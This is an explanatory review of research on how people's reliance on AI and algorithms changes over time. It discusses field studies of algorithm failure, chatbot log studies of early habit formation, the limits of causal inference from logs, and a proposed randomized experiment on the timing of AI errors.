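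Over a long enough period, people may also judge a system by more than its errors. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) is based on interviews with logistics experts about their long-term work with an AI planning system. They came to trust it although they knew it was imperfect, and their trust also depended on its transparency, its consistency and their own values about working with people. If these factors come to outweigh errors, the order of early successes and failures should matter less.

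### A logistics algorithm that failed and came back

The best field evidence on recovery comes from an experiment in the logistics industry, reported in *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025). When an algorithm temporarily malfunctioned, people relied on it less, and the joint performance of people and algorithm suffered. The damage did not fully disappear after the algorithm was working normally again.

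An incomplete recovery can be rational. Suppose an unbiased learner starts with a Beta(2,2) prior and sees 50 recommendations, 45 of them right. The learner then expects the algorithm to be right 87% of the time. Five wrong recommendations in a row lower that to 80%. If the algorithm is then right 90% of the time again, the learner needs about 147 more recommendations to get back to 87%. But if the failure was an obvious outage with a known cause, the learner has little reason to count it against the algorithm's accuracy and should recover almost at once.

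The length of the follow-up also affects how to interpret the result. Lower reliance a few days after a repair could be ordinary caution, but if reliance were still lower after several months of good recommendations, that would be much harder to explain without habit, avoidance or a lasting bad opinion of the AI.

Du and colleagues report that the failure can encourage people who had relied heavily on the algorithm to overcome their over-reliance and put more effort into evaluating and improving its recommendations. People who had relied on it less had less over-reliance to correct, so a failure might push them further towards under-reliance, but this is a guess. People whose reliance is unusually high in one period also tend to be closer to average in the next, even without a failure, so the heavy users should be compared with equally reliant users whose algorithm kept working.

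This experiment tested the effect of a temporary failure, but not whether its timing mattered. It makes lasting effects of bad experience more plausible, but a breakdown in the tenth month might have the same effect as one in the first week. To find out, researchers would have to cause the same breakdown soon after the algorithm's introduction at some depots and much later at others, then follow both groups for the same length of time after the repair.

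### Eighteen days of financial predictions

*A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres, 2022) reports two studies conducted outside the laboratory, in which 401 participants made financial predictions over 18 days with advice from either a human or an algorithm. The advice was accurate for some and inaccurate for others, and the researchers tracked how much participants used it.

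When the advice was inaccurate, people used it less if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human. This penalty was strong at first and then faded along a logarithmic curve, and people's use of advice stabilized over the days. The researchers say this suggests that "first impressions are crucial".

The curve is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because an unbiased learner's opinion also changes fastest at the start. As an extreme case, suppose such a learner starts with a Beta(2,2) prior on the adviser's accuracy and gets one answer a day, always wrong. The learner's estimate of that accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.09 over 18 days, and more than half of the drop comes in the first three. Later errors change the estimate less because the learner already expects them.

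Chacón Hiriart and colleagues compared accurate with inaccurate advisers, and humans with algorithms, but not early errors with late ones. Most clearly, they found that people punish an algorithm more than a human for advice of the same quality, and that this can continue for more than two weeks. An algorithm that starts badly may therefore have more to make up for than a person who does, but the study does not establish that it cannot recover.

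Chacon, Reyes and Kausel (2025), in *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?*, compared engineers with other people in two similar studies, where a total of 427 participants predicted exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days. Engineers used inaccurate algorithms significantly less as the days passed, so they were still reacting to errors well after their first encounter with the system.

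### Habits in chat logs

Two studies from 2026 used records of real conversations to follow far more people for far longer. Both found that people settle into habits early.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of the remaining users were probably new. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

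Individual users changed little over six months. The complexity of their messages rose by 6 to 10%, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by at most 2%. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. The gap between light and heavy users was about ten times the change within individuals, and heavy users already differed from light users in their earliest conversations. The number of different purposes and subjects in people's conversations fell by roughly 10 to 30%.

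In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 users of a free website that offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. Among the 2,032 most regular users, the number of different requests kept growing steadily, while the number of different phrasings levelled off within about five sessions. According to the researchers' fitted curves, an average user had tried about 14 kinds of request after 20 sessions but only three or four phrasings.

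People who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it at a rate of 29% afterwards, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. People whose first few prompts were more varied also kept using the site for longer.

There is some evidence that a model update can lead people to change settled habits. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their last prompts to GPT-3.5 had become very similar to each other, but their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from these about as much as a beginner's prompts differ from one another. These people had chosen to switch, so they may already have been inclined to experiment.

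Neither study measured reliance. The logs record what people typed and what the chatbot replied, but not whether anyone believed, checked or acted on a reply. A person can phrase requests the same way for a year while becoming much more suspicious of the answers. The researchers also did not establish which early answers were wrong. Hicke and Tomlinson used a language model to judge whether each task had been completed. They treat the completion figures with caution because two human annotators agreed with each other on only 62% of a sample.

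Hicke and Tomlinson analyzed data from the website that Zhu and colleagues used and found that its visitors resembled Copilot's most active users much more than Copilot's casual users. Habits may form differently among people who try a chatbot once a month.

### Why logs cannot isolate early experience

Researchers cannot tell from logs alone whether bad early answers reduced anyone's reliance on the AI a month later, even if they know exactly which early answers were wrong and how much each person relied on the AI at that point. People who write vague requests or bring harder problems will get more bad answers in their first week, and they will probably keep getting them. Their low reliance in week five could be a response to the bad answers they are getting that week.

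The result for "please" has a related problem, because differences between people that existed before they used the chatbot could produce the whole gap. Suppose early experience has no effect and nobody's habits change. One person in ten writes "please" in half of their sessions, and everyone else writes it in one session out of a hundred. People who used the word in their first five sessions would then use it in 35% of later sessions, and the rest would use it in 1%, which is a wider gap than the real one.

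Zhu and colleagues tried to account for differences between users by giving each user a baseline in their statistical model, and early use of a word still strongly predicted later use. But this kind of model normally relies on the baselines being unrelated to early behaviour, and a polite person's baseline makes an early "please" more likely. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot support causal claims.

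Logs can also hide a real effect. If a good start makes some people rely on an AI more and a bad start makes others rely on it less, the average may not change. Hicke and Tomlinson mention this possibility for their own results. They also had to drop people with fewer than four active days from the comparison of quarters, because those people had too little activity to divide. That group would include anyone who got two bad answers and never came back.

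Studying a faulty release could partly avoid these problems, since the fault would affect everyone who happened to join that week. Researchers could compare these people with those who joined a week earlier and encountered the same fault about a week after joining. But people who join at different times can differ considerably, as the Copilot data show, so the comparison would be most reliable between people who joined only days apart.

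### Randomizing the first week

A company could run a proper test on expense claims it has already audited. It would know the right decision on each claim, could record the AI's answers in advance, and wouldn't risk paying out on a mistake.

In the first week, every employee would check the same 50 claims and learn the right decision after each. The AI would get 35 right and 15 wrong. Researchers would randomly assign employees to see most of the errors on Monday and Tuesday, see most of them on Thursday and Friday, or see them spread evenly through the week. From the second week on, everyone would get the same claims in the same order, with the same version of the AI. Researchers would measure over-reliance and under-reliance in weeks two, five and nine, using some claims for which employees never learned the outcome.

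To test the effect of avoidance, half of the employees would see the AI's answer to every claim, and the others would see it only if they asked.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that could add to this. Some people have the algorithm throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. Researchers can then separate the algorithm's immediate effect on first-time users from its habituation effect, the additional effect of having used it all along. The two can cancel out, since an AI might help newcomers at first and then lead them to over-rely on it. In the expense-claim test, employees who first received the AI in week nine would show how people treat it without past experience of it. Employees who lost it in week nine would show whether relying on it had made them worse at checking claims themselves.

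Wang and Baiocchi assume that giving one person the algorithm does not affect anyone else's decisions. Employees who have lunch together would break that assumption, because someone with a bad first week would soon hear from someone with a good one. The company could avoid this by giving everyone in an office the same order, but the study would then need a larger sample. To have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two orders, researchers would need about 390 people in each group if everyone worked separately. With offices of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' reliance, they would need about 570 in each group. The expense of studies this large probably helps explain why so many experiments end within the hour.

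The results in week nine would show why any effect remained. If order still made a difference only among people who could skip the AI's answers, disuse would be the likely cause. If it also made a difference among people who had seen every answer, researchers could ask them how often they expected the AI to be right. A gap in those estimates would mean that the first impression had lasted. If the estimates matched but people still used the AI differently, habit would be the better explanation.
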